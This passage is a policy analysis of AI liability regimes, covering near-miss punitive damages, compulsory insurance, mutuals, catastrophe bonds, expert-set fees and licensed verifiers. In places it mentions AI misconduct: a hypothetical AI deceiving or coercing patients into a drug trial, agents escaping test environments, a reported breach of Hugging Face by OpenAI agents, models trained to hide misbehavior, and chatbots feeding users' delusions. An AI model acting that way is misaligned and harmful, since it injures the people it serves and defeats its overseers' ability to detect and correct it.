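Developers have two further defenses, both untested on appeal. The first is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields websites from liability for what their users post. Schonander and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, argue that it does not cover text that a company's own model helped to write, but De Chiara and colleagues consider the question unsettled. The second is free speech. The *Garcia* court let Character Technologies invoke its users' right to receive speech but was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

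Under strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, a claimant does not have to prove carelessness or a defect. The claimant must show that the activity is uncommon and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Using a chatbot is plainly common, since more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, by OpenAI's count. Training the most advanced models is a better candidate because only a few companies do it. A judge would still have to accept that careful developers cannot make those models safe, and AI executives' public warnings may help claimants show this. The Future of Life Institute's bill would impose strict liability by statute for catastrophic harm, and Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

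### Charging for near misses

Strict liability would not change the developer's decision in the running example, because with $700 million in assets, it would save only $7 million by spending $10 million on testing. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes collecting the missing damages earlier, from accidents that a developer can afford to pay for.

In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug and deceives or coerces patients into joining. Some of them fall ill and sue. Their injuries are small enough to compensate, but the failure that caused them might have led to a catastrophe in other circumstances. The court would therefore add punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's own loss, to cover the catastrophic risk that the developer took. Each plaintiff would receive

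S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA).

N is the expected harm, judged at the time of training or release, for which damages would be too large to collect. CP is the plaintiff's own compensation, and CT is all the compensable harm the developer should have expected to cause. The last fraction, explained below, gives some injuries more weight than others.

Suppose near misses are ten times as likely as the catastrophe, so that the chance of one is 20% without the testing and 10% with it. Without testing, the expected catastrophic harm is $200 million. Dividing this by the 20% chance of a near miss gives an award of $1 billion. With testing, both figures halve and the award is the same, so each near miss stands for $1 billion of expected harm. (This ignores the victims' ordinary compensation and the $700 million that the developer could pay after a catastrophe.)

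The developer cannot pay $1 billion either, so a near miss would cost it the whole $700 million. But testing now reduces the chance of losing that money by ten percentage points. That reduction is worth $70 million and the tests cost $10 million, so the developer tests. The same is true of any developer with at least $100 million, a tenth of the threshold under ordinary strict liability.

The calculation depends on using *expected* compensable harm for CT. Weil suggests that courts could estimate it from the harm a system has actually done, since the developer would presumably withdraw the system after its first serious failure. In this example, that shortcut would cut the award for a near miss without testing from $1 billion to $200 million, because the jury would treat the one accident it saw as all the expected harm. Testing would still save the developer money, but after testing it would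 expect to pay only $10 million for $100 million of remaining risk, so it would still release models that are not worth the danger.

### Which injuries should count most

A developer might respond to such awards by preventing the injuries that lead to lawsuits without reducing the catastrophic risk. The fraction EP/EA is meant to stop this. EP measures how much the precautions that would have prevented the plaintiff's injury also reduce the uninsurable risk. EP is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the uninsurable risk, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%. EA is the average of EP over all compensable harms.

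If half of the expected near misses involve agents escaping from test environments, with an EP of 1, and half involve bad medical advice, with an EP of 0.2, the average EP is 0.6. For equally large injuries, an escape would then lead to an award of about $1.67 billion and bad advice to an award of about $333 million. A developer that could pay either award in full would have five times as much reason to prevent an escape as to prevent bad advice. A developer with $700 million in assets would lose only about twice as much from an escape as from bad advice.

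OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 looks like the kind of near miss that would be weighted heavily. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). Precautions that keep agents from breaking out and attacking another company would probably also reduce the chance of a much worse escape.

However, US courts could not award Weil's damages today. They generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct and have no precedent for basing them on a disaster that did not happen. The Supreme Court also held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. A $1 billion award for a near miss that did $5 million of damage would be 200 times the compensation. Legislation could remove the first two obstacles but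 not the constitutional limit.

### Who estimates the probability

Someone has to estimate N for a catastrophe that nobody has seen. Weil would have juries do this, guided by expert witnesses and tests of the model. For each route to disaster, one set of tests would estimate the chance that the model is capable of taking it, and another the chance that a capable model would do so. Adding up the expected harm over the routes the experts identify gives a lower bound, because they may have missed some.

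The estimate must also exclude hindsight. Experts can use a near miss to identify which routes to examine, but the jury must decide what a reasonable person would have believed at the time, given the information the developer had or should have had. Weil accepts that there may be no single right answer and wants juries to choose within the reasonable range.

That range could be very wide. Weil gives the example of a system with a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction. If a court valued 8 billion lives at $10 million each, the punitive damages would total $80 billion. If the court instead accepted a witness's estimate of one in ten million, they would fall to $8 billion, and no existing test can reliably distinguish between those two probabilities.

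In the running example, the developer would still break even on testing if the jury underestimated the chance of catastrophe tenfold. The award would fall to $100 million, and testing would save the developer $10 million, which is what it costs. An overestimate would not affect this developer much, because the correct award already exceeds its assets, but it could stop a richer developer from releasing a useful model.

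### Whether developers would hide the warnings

Developers could also reduce near misses without making their models safer, for example by training a model to avoid visible misbehavior or by settling complaints before anyone investigates. Weil argues that such tactics wouldn't lower expected punitive damages unless they eliminated compensable harm. If near misses become rarer but the catastrophic risk stays the same, each remaining near miss accounts for more of the expected harm, so the award for it rises.

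This works only if the developer can pay the larger award. In the table, hiding halves the near misses but leaves the catastrophic risk at 2%.

| Developer's choice | Chance of near miss | Chance of catastrophe | Award per near miss | Expected awards | Expected payment with $700 million in assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither tests nor hides | 20% | 2% | $1 billion | $200 million | $140 million |
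| Tests | 10% | 1% | $1 billion | $100 million | $70 million |
| Hides warning signs | 10% | 2% | $2 billion | $200 million | $70 million |

A developer with $2 billion or more gains nothing by hiding warnings. For a developer with $700 million, hiding them saves as much in near-miss payments as testing does, because it cannot pay even the first $1 billion of the award. Testing also saves it $7 million in expected losses from the catastrophe, but the tests cost $10 million, so it would rather hide the warnings if it can do so for less than $3 million. Deterring a rich developer also requires the jury to notice the hiding, because if the jury kept awarding $1 billion, hiding would halve that developer's payments too.

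Some catastrophes might come without any near misses, and Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, concedes that the proposal would not work for them. Weil also doubts that damages can do much about harm with a long chain of causes, such as election misinformation, or about governments, whose officials respond more to politics than to money. Foreign developers may have few assets within a court's reach, although treaties could help. Liability also does not solve the underfunding of safety research, whose benefits go largely to a developer's rivals and the public, so Weil suggests prizes and subsidies.

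### US policy and the bills in Congress

The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new AI rules. In October 2026 its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy the harm. But *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that legal experts doubt current cybersecurity and product law is strong enough, and that few precedents settle whether the developer or the user pays when an agent causes harm.

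Bessent accused AI companies of seeking an exemption from liability. In the request at issue, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations between companies. OpenAI, however, had earlier backed an Illinois bill that would have limited liability for harm from AI.

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act around the start of October (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). It would make developers liable for hacking by their agents if the developers failed to put reasonable safeguards in place even though they knew, or had reason to know, that the agents could hack. This is closer to negligence than to strict liability, so a court would again have to examine the developer's safety effort. The bill also provides for criminal liability,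 and Murphy said executives could go to prison (MeriTalk, *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*). The prospect of prison can deter executives even if their company could never pay for the damage.

Other senators, including Majority Leader John Thune, were discussing a duty of care in September. Under it, the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm and send government auditors to test their products, according to Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). President Trump said existing powers were adequate, which suggested he would not sign such a bill.

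The AI LEAD Act, which senators introduced in September 2025, would apply product liability to AI developers and let individuals, states and the US attorney general sue in federal court (Barnes & Thornburg, *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?*, 2026). Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft goes further in one respect, because claimants would not have to prove that a better design existed if the one at issue was "manifestly unreasonable" (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*, 2026). In the House, Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

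### The main US cases

The largest group of private suits is the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, twelve cases that a California court coordinated in San Francisco in February 2026. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI rushed a flattering, overly agreeable chatbot to market without adequate testing, and that the chatbot reinforced users' delusions and suicidal thoughts.

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his delusions. His estate, representing a customer, sued in federal court, and hers, representing a third party, sued in state court. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss his estate's case as a duplicate of hers, partly because encouraging self-harm and encouraging harm to others raise different questions, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.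 The judge did not decide whether OpenAI was at fault.

OpenAI is also fighting three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. In October 2026, it asked a federal court to dismiss them, arguing that it is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

*How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) notes that the eight states that sued OpenAI on October 14 each filed in their own courts. Besides the harm itself, the states complain that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe. Consumer-protection law covers misleading marketing of services as well as goods, so for this claim the states may not need to prove that ChatGPT is a product.

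Some of these cases may never produce a ruling because the defendants settle, and a settlement sets no precedent. Character.AI, the chatbot company in *Garcia*, agreed in January 2026 to settle suits over harm to teenagers, according to AI Productivity.

### European law

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Claimants must prove that the product was defective and caused their injury, but not that the producer was at fault. The directive applies to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. Only individuals can claim compensation under it, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use it.

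A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with claims based on fault. De Chiara and colleagues describe it as creating a presumption of fault for AI operators across a broad range of damage, which would have required operators to show that they had been careful. The EU abandoned the proposal in early 2025, so each member state's law still determines the burden of proof in those claims.

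## The case for insurance, industry pools and bonds

The law can require a developer that could never pay for a catastrophe to find a backer with more money. The backer might be an insurer, a group of rival developers, investors or the government. It promises to cover some of the harm and, in most designs, charges the developer in advance according to the risk. The developer then pays for the risk it creates before any accident, instead of only after one that would bankrupt it. Because the backer's own money is at stake, it has a reason to inspect the developer and insist on precautions.

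Five designs apply this idea to AI. A mutual, in the third row, is an insurer whose customers own it.

| Design | Who pays before an accident | Who pays after one | What triggers payment | What lowers the developer's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | Developer | Insurer, up to a limit | A successful claim | Effort the insurer can see |
| Shared residual liability | Nobody | Developer, then its rivals | Damages the developer cannot pay | A lower score on a risk formula |
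| Mutual | Member developers | The mutual, up to a limit | A successful claim | Effort the other members can see |
| Catastrophe bond | Developer | Investors, up to the sum they put in | An event defined in the bond | A better safety rating |
| Government indemnity | Developer | Government | A disaster the program covers | Lower risk estimates from experts |

### How a premium can pay for testing

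The developer in the running example has $700 million and could spend $10 million on testing to cut the chance of a $10 billion accident from 2% to 1%. Suppose the law makes it buy $2 billion of liability insurance. The accident would use up the whole policy, so the fair premium, which just covers the insurer's expected payout, is 2% of $2 billion, or $40 million. If the developer tests and the insurer can see that it did, the fair premium falls to $20 million. The $20 million saving is twice the cost of the tests, so the developer runs them. Testing also cuts the expected loss of its own assets by $7 million, as it did without insurance.

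If the insurer cannot see whether the developer tests, it has to charge the same premium either way, and the $20 million saving disappears. The developer is left with the $7 million and skips the tests.

Even an imperfect audit can make testing worthwhile for the developer. Suppose the insurer gives the full discount if the developer passes an audit, and one audit in four is wrong. Testing then raises the chance of the discount from 25% to 75%, which is worth $10 million. Together with the $7 million, that easily covers the cost of the tests. A larger policy can make up for a less accurate audit. The audit needs to be right only about 58% of the time with $2 billion of cover, but 80% of the time with $500 million, because the discount is then only $5 million.

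Insurance can also reduce care. A developer that has $2 billion in assets and might cause a $2 billion accident has good reason to test, since it would bear the whole loss. If it buys full cover from an insurer that cannot see its effort, that reason disappears. The usual remedy is a deductible, the first part of the loss, which the policyholder pays. In this case the deductible would have to be at least $1 billion.

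The premium affects release decisions as well as testing. If the developer has $2 billion of cover and the insurer can see how much effort the developer makes, a release costs the developer $37 million: $10 million for tests, $20 million for the premium and $7 million in expected losses of its own. Without insurance, the release would cost it $14 million. The cost with insurance is closer to the $110 million that the release costs society, but still far below it.

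### Compulsory liability insurance

Gabriel Weil, who proposed punitive damages for near misses, also wants insurance to be compulsory. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) presents compulsory insurance as an alternative to licensed verifiers, who would not risk their own capital on their judgments. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent, so it would not need to judge which models are safe. Developers would get no immunity from lawsuits.

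Insurers would base premiums on what they can observe before any loss, such as the computing power used in training, the results of safety tests and how widely the developer releases its models. They would charge extra where the risk was hard to judge, which would give developers a reason to be open. Each policy would cover the whole company for a year. The insurer would reassess the policy after a major change, such as a new frontier training run or a decision to publish a model's weights (the numbers needed to run it). It could also refuse to continue cover until the developer fixed a problem.

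*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that insurers who cannot judge how careful a company is can still charge by the scale of its operations, which discourages risky activity but does not reward care. They can also make particular precautions a condition of cover, as cyber insurers did with multi-factor authentication, but this works only for precautions they can name and check.

Policyholders will try to get around whatever the insurer measures. In *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, Chen (2026) studies companies that run AI agents and pay a charge for each risky action. A company could declare a reliable model and run a worse one, or divide its actions among related firms so that each appears to take little risk. If the contract treated failed commands as safe actions and charged nothing for them, the company could even gain from an agent that often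 produces garbled commands. Chen proposes adding up the exposure of all firms under common control, charging a fee for failed commands and penalizing false reports about the model. The insurer must still be able to find out which firms are under common control.

Pricing is harder without a record of past losses. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites before there was any history of satellite losses, and that they need only a price they are willing to commit to. That price may be high. Insurers told Cristian Trout, who wrote *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, that they might cover a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic AI risk for an annual premium of 6–10% of the coverage limit, but that cover would probably be unavailable much beyond $500 million. Hindustan Times reported that the market does not currently offer AI developers cover in the billions.

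Insurers do worst with dangers they have not thought of. Before September 11, 2001, they generally included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport then rose more than 275-fold. The US government has since required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that it do the same for the most severe AI risks.

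The most serious objection is that a large enough catastrophe would bankrupt the insurer too. If an insurer with $200 million of capital sold the $2 billion policy, it could lose at most $200 million, so it could charge as little as $4 million without the testing and $2 million with it. Testing would then save the developer $2 million in premiums, which is too little to change its decision. Solvency rules can prevent this, but they don't help with harm above the policy limit. If the possible harm rose from $10 billion to $1 trillion, the fair premium for $2 billion of cover would stay the same.

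Weil accepts that for extreme risks, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. The proposal would therefore make insurers publish their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and add public oversight of risks that premiums don't reflect. Weil also expects the precautions that reduce insurable losses, such as better containment and closer monitoring of agents, to reduce the extreme risks. Like near-miss damages, insurance against these losses does little about a danger that causes no smaller accidents first, because the insurer would have no claims to pay and little reason to look for it.

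### The nuclear model

Many of these proposals borrow from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. American utilities had been reluctant to build nuclear plants because they could not buy affordable insurance. The act placed liability for an accident on the plant's operator and set up layers of funding to pay for it.

Private insurance pays first. Insurers pooled their capital in a joint underwriting association, American Nuclear Insurers, and nuclear operators have to buy its cover. The pool employs nuclear engineers who inspect each plant, and a poor result adds a surcharge to the premium. This layer rewards an operator's own effort most directly. The surcharges tend to agree with the government regulator's findings, which suggests that the inspectors detect real differences between plants.

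If an accident at any licensed reactor causes more damage than the private cover pays for, every operator in the country owes a payment, called a retrospective assessment, for each of its licensed reactors. This raises far more money than one operator has, and gives operators a reason to care how their competitors run their plants.

The government added an indemnity, a promise to cover losses beyond the private money. But Trout (2024) points out in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that it charged operators according to a plant's maximum power output. An operator could lower the fee by designing a smaller plant but not by running it more carefully.

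The nuclear pool also provides some evidence that insurers can price rare disasters. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation. The government-commissioned estimate that was then the latest was once in 20,000 years. A later review of incidents found that the insurers had been closer to the truth. However, they have been cautious about how much cover they offer. After inflation, the pool provides little more per plant than it did in 1957.

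Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, would apply the nuclear model to AI. Developers alone would be liable for catastrophes, whether or not they were at fault, up to a fixed limit, and they would have to carry insurance. Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, proposes compulsory private insurance, an industry pool for recurring smaller losses and federal reinsurance for the worst cases. There are far fewer frontier AI developers than U.S. reactors, so each developer would owe a much larger share of any assessment charged after an accident.

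### Making rivals share the loss

Friedman would apply the retrospective layer to AI. If a developer caused a catastrophe and ran out of money, the other frontier developers would pay the remaining damages. A formula would set each developer's share by its riskiness, using measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. The scheme is based on the state funds that make insurers cover an insolvent competitor's claims.

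In the running example, the developer would pay its $700 million and its rivals the remaining $9.3 billion. The developer's incentive does not change, since it still loses everything in an accident and still saves only $7 million by testing. But the tests would now save its rivals $93 million in expected payments. A rival with an 11% share would gain even if it paid for all $10 million of testing. Smaller rivals would have to agree to split the cost, and each would prefer that the others paid.

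Friedman expects developers to respond by monitoring each other, sharing safety tools and agreeing on common practices. But a developer has no right to inspect a competitor's systems or order it to run a test, and the competitor has good commercial reasons to refuse. A careful company with a 20% share could therefore owe $1.86 billion for an accident it had no power to prevent. The formula does not protect the company much either, because it uses computing power, model size and revenue, which mostly measure how big a developer is. The company could reduce its share by training smaller models, but not by doing more testing.

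Cooperation also creates a risk of collusion, because companies that meet to agree on safety practices could use the meetings to slow competition. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would be legal under antitrust law but suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt. An exemption would have to be narrow, since a broad one would also protect agreements to slow competition.

Under shared liability, a developer could take less care if its rivals started paying while it still had money. Friedman's simplest safeguard is for rivals to pay only once the responsible developer can pay no more. That might destroy a company close to an important safety advance, so Friedman also considers having rivals pay earlier and the responsible developer repay them over time. The total payment is still limited to what the industry can afford, and a disaster big enough to bankrupt one developer might reduce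 the value of all the others at the same time.

### An insurer owned by its customers

A mutual would give developers the right to inspect each other, which shared liability does not. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, by Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist (2026), proposes that frontier developers form one. It would enforce safety standards, have members review each other's incidents, and pool money for safety research. Kvist co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an insurance start-up where Trout has also worked, so both have a commercial interest in the growth of AI insurance. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, also by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, cites an early precedent, the fire mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged its members to build in brick.

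*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* gives the most detailed design. A few leading developers would have to carry about $2 billion or more of cover for specified catastrophes, and the policy could not exclude biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure. The insurer would need a high financial-strength rating. Developers could not use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because a captive would put no outside money at risk and have little reason to challenge the parent's judgment. If the developers failed to form a mutual insurer, the government would force insurance companies into a joint underwriting association like the nuclear one. Premiums would then be higher, which gives developers a reason to form the mutual.

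A mutual returns its surplus to its members, so they benefit when losses fall. It could also borrow their engineers, who would know what to look for. But it must still base each member's premium on that member's risk. With five equal members and one flat premium, a developer that tested would receive only a fifth of the $20 million saving. Its total gain would be $11 million, just enough to justify the tests. With ten members, the gain would fall to $9 million and the developer would skip the tests.

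A mutual with few members would also struggle to cover a large claim. If five developers each paid the fair annual premium of $20 million, a single $2 billion claim would use up 20 years of premiums. Shipowners' mutuals insure more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage, but they spread their losses over thousands of ships. An AI mutual would need substantial starting capital, the right to collect more from members after an accident, or reinsurance.

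Members might also be too lenient with each other. The nuclear industry's experience is fairly encouraging. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experts from one company to inspect another. In the Los Angeles Times article *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), a member of the institute's advisory board credits it with making plants safer. The board member attributes the operators' cooperation to their fear that one more accident would destroy public confidence in all of them, and doubts that AI companies would lend out key employees or risk exposing their secrets. Utilities that sell power in different regions also have less to hide from each other than AI developers competing for the same customers.

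A mutual's incentives also depend on the liability rule. Under negligence, courts often judge a company against what others in its industry do, so a mutual that insured the whole industry could keep claims down by keeping standards low. It would also have little interest in research that might raise them. Strict liability removes the incentive to keep standards low because members would pay for the harm whatever the standard was.

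### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers already sell some of their hurricane and earthquake risk to investors through catastrophe bonds. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), an essay by Reti and Weil in AI Frontiers, proposes the same for AI. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets, and the developer pays them interest every year. They get their money back when the bond ends unless a defined catastrophe happens first, in which case the money goes to pay for the damage. Because the cash is set aside from the start, the payout doesn't depend on a backer staying solvent, but each dollar of cover requires a dollar of investors' money.

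The interest would depend partly on a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent rating of each developer's safety practices. The essay assumes that investors expect to lose 2% of their money a year and want an extra return of four to six times that amount for taking on such an uncertain risk. Interest would then be 10–14% a year. If five developers each paid about $10 million, they could support $350–500 million of cover.

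At those prices, even a small bond could change behavior. Suppose the developer in the running example issued a $100 million bond with an extra return of five times the expected loss. It would pay 12%, or $12 million, without testing, and 6%, or $6 million, if it tested and the index fully reflected the tests. The $6 million saving, added to the usual $7 million, would bring its total gain from testing to $13 million, so it would test. Because investors charge several times the expected loss, a fall in that loss lowers the price by several times as much. As with ordinary insurance, regulators would probably have to require a developer with few assets to buy this protection. The essay suggests that this could be a condition of a license.

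Each way of defining the catastrophe has a weakness. A court judgment is an accurate trigger, but victims and investors could wait years for it. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a certain amount of resources without permission, would release the money quickly, but it is hard to choose events that reliably indicate a disaster. Paying when AI-related losses across the industry pass a threshold avoids arguments about who was responsible but makes careful developers pay for careless ones. The essay suggests a combination in which a technical failure moves the money into escrow and a court later decides whether to release it.

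Under a variant called AI risk bonds, each developer would write its own trigger. Supporters argue that nobody else can list in advance all the ways a model might misbehave, and that investors would demand more interest if the definition were weak. Investors may well do that if a definition is vague, because they cannot tell when they would lose their money, but they should welcome a narrow one. If the developer narrowed the trigger to cover only half of the possible accidents, the investors' expected loss would fall from 2% to 1%, the same reduction that $10 million of testing achieves. That would suit both the developer and the investors, but the victims, who have no part in the deal, would go unpaid half the time. A regulator or some other outsider therefore has to approve the triggers.

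Investors may ask for still more interest on AI bonds because an AI catastrophe would probably cause AI shares to crash, so they would lose on the bond just when their other investments were falling. Hurricane bonds don't have this drawback because a hurricane has little effect on the stock market.

### A government fee set by experts

Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that the government cover losses too large for any private backer. Developers would have to join the program and pay a fee before each training run above a certain size. The government would estimate how much damage various disasters could do, and experts, including the developers, would estimate how likely each disaster is in a yearly survey.

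A fee that accurately reflected all the harm, and replaced the developer's own liability, would solve both problems in the running example. The fee would be $200 million without testing and $100 million with it, so the developer would test. Testing and the fee would together cost $110 million, so the developer would release the model only if its value exceeded that amount, which is the right threshold for society. Setting the fee accurately requires honest probabilities from the survey. Because the events in question may never happen, those probabilities cannot be checked simply by waiting to see who was right.

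Trout's answer is the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how the other experts will answer it. The method then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

score = ln(actual share giving the answer / average predicted share).

Suppose the experts are asked whether a certain kind of training run has more than a 1% chance of causing a disaster. On average they predict that 25% will say yes, but 40% do. Those who say yes score ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47. The other 60% say no, compared with an average prediction of 75%, and score ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22. A second part of the score rewards experts for accurately predicting the others' answers.

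The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about what others think. An expert who has seen something alarming suspects that others have seen it too, and expects people who haven't to underestimate how many are worried. The expert's honest answer is therefore the one most likely to be surprisingly common. This makes honesty the best strategy for anyone who expects most of the others to be honest, but the honest majority can still be wrong, and the survey will miss a danger that nobody has noticed.

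Developers have a reason to understate the risk, because a low estimate reduces their fees. Trout suggests making the survey's rewards large enough to outweigh this, or leaving out a developer's own answers when calculating its fee. Under the second option, a developer's answers would affect only its competitors' fees, which gives it a reason to exaggerate the risk instead. Independent experts would therefore have to outnumber the developers by a wide margin.

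The scoring method is also vulnerable to collusion, since experts who agree on their answers in advance can earn rewards without revealing anything. Trout proposes fining colluders heavily, paying whistleblowers and banning participants from polling the experts just before the official survey.

What the fee is based on may matter more than the survey. Trout recommends a fee that depends on effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If the fee depended on nothing else, it would have the same fault that Trout finds in the nuclear fees, because a developer could lower it by training a smaller model but not by testing a large one better. For the fee to reflect safety effort, the experts would have to judge each developer separately, and most experts would know little about a given developer's effort.

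Trout acknowledges that a government could not compensate anyone after an existential catastrophe. Unlike any other form of backing, the fee would still discourage developers from risking one, because they would have to pay it before training began.

Trout would spend the fees on safety research through quadratic financing, which gives more public money to projects with many contributors. In the standard formula, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four developers give $1 million each, the project gets $16 million, $12 million of it from the fund, whereas a project that gets $4 million from a single developer receives nothing from the fund. This would give developers a reason to support research that helps all of them, though the government would have to stop a single company from posing as several contributors.

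## The case for licensed private verifiers

Insurers, courts and regulators can reward a developer for testing only if somebody competent has checked the tests. Supporters of licensed verifiers want a private industry to do that checking. The government would decide how safe AI has to be and license several organizations to assess developers. Those organizations would compete for developers' business.

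### Public goals and private methods

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) presents the original version of the idea, first published in 2019. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which the scheme would regulate. They argue that governments cannot turn their goals into technical requirements fast enough to keep up with AI. Industry bodies can write technical standards, but voters have no control over them, and many of the choices involved are political, such as what counts as discrimination by a hiring algorithm. The public also cannot easily get access to the standards. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen AI standards and had to agree not to share them.

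Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, the government sets the required outcome, which can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as keeping financial markets stable. Private regulators work out how to achieve it, and every company in the market must hire one. The private regulator can write rules, monitor the company's systems and, with government authority, collect fines. Companies can switch regulators, so the regulators compete on cost and efficiency. Each regulator must show that it achieves the government's outcomes or lose its license, so they are not supposed to compete on how much safety they deliver. Hadfield and Clark hope that this competition will attract investment in new methods, such as software that automatically searches for ways around a model's safeguards.

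*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version. Developers that joined would have to meet a private body's standards and pass a yearly audit. In return, they would get a safe harbor, so nobody could sue them for injuries or losses caused by people misusing their models. Ball compares AI to the telephone network, where a fraud victim cannot sue the phone company.

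The safe harbor would not protect a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, nor would it cover harm from the developer's own use of its models. It might therefore block the suits over the Florida State University shooting, but Hugging Face could still sue OpenAI over the July breach. Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, has turned the proposal into model legislation, according to Weil.

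### What a developer gains by passing

The reward for passing can be a safe harbor, evidence that helps in court, or simply compliance with a legal duty. Each has a different effect on the developer with $700 million in the running example. Under negligence, with a court that decides one case in four wrongly, that developer skipped the tests because they cost $10 million and would have saved it only $8.75 million in expected damages, although they would have halved the 2% chance of an accident.

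Suppose a verifier certifies only developers that do the testing, and using the certificate as evidence cuts the chance of wrongly blaming a careful developer from 25% to 10%. The table uses these assumptions and leaves out the verifier's fee.

| What the developer gets | Chance of paying damages if it tests | Chance if it does not | What testing saves it | Assets at which testing pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
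| No certificate | 0.25% | 1.5% | $8.75 million | $800 million |
| Evidence in court | 0.1% | 1.5% | $9.8 million | $714 million |
| Full safe harbor | 0% | 1.5% | $10.5 million | $667 million |
| A published report that makes the court always right | 0% | 2% | $14 million | $500 million |

The safe harbor is barely enough to persuade this developer to test, and a verifier's fee above $500,000 would make testing not worthwhile. If certification only counted as favorable evidence in court, the incentive would be slightly too weak. Requiring developers to be assessed, with no legal reward, can work better than either if the findings become public, because they expose careless developers as well as protecting careful ones. If a report recommended the $10 million of testing and the developer skipped it, a negligence claimant could also cite that as the precaution the developer failed to take.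 Under a voluntary scheme, the lack of a certificate is much weaker evidence of carelessness, since a careful developer may not have applied.

A voluntary scheme also appeals least to the developers with the weakest incentives. Under strict liability, a full safe harbor would be worth up to $200 million to a developer that could pay for the whole accident, but at most $14 million to the developer with $700 million, because that is all it expects to pay without testing.

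Ball also suggests weaker rewards. The protection could stop at a certain level of damage, such as $500 million, or the court could presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the victim proves otherwise. Ball expects that some companies would decline to join if offered only this presumption.

### The state and federal texts

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, is the most developed of the American texts. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in July 2026, after a June discussion draft, the House's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). California's SB 813, which Fathom supported, failed this session, and Connecticut enacted a pilot program in the spring. Weil describes both state measures and adds that Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea.

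| | California SB 813 | Connecticut pilot | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Developers that want the protection | Companies that want a certificate | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Frontier developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Who approves verifiers | State attorney general | State consumer-protection department, up to five | Director of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
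| What the developer gets | A shield from tort liability | Help in court, short of full protection | Compliance with a duty | Compliance with a duty |

Neither federal text gives developers a safe harbor. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in this area, including outside audits. A voluntary certificate such as Connecticut's might still be allowed, because it imposes no duty.

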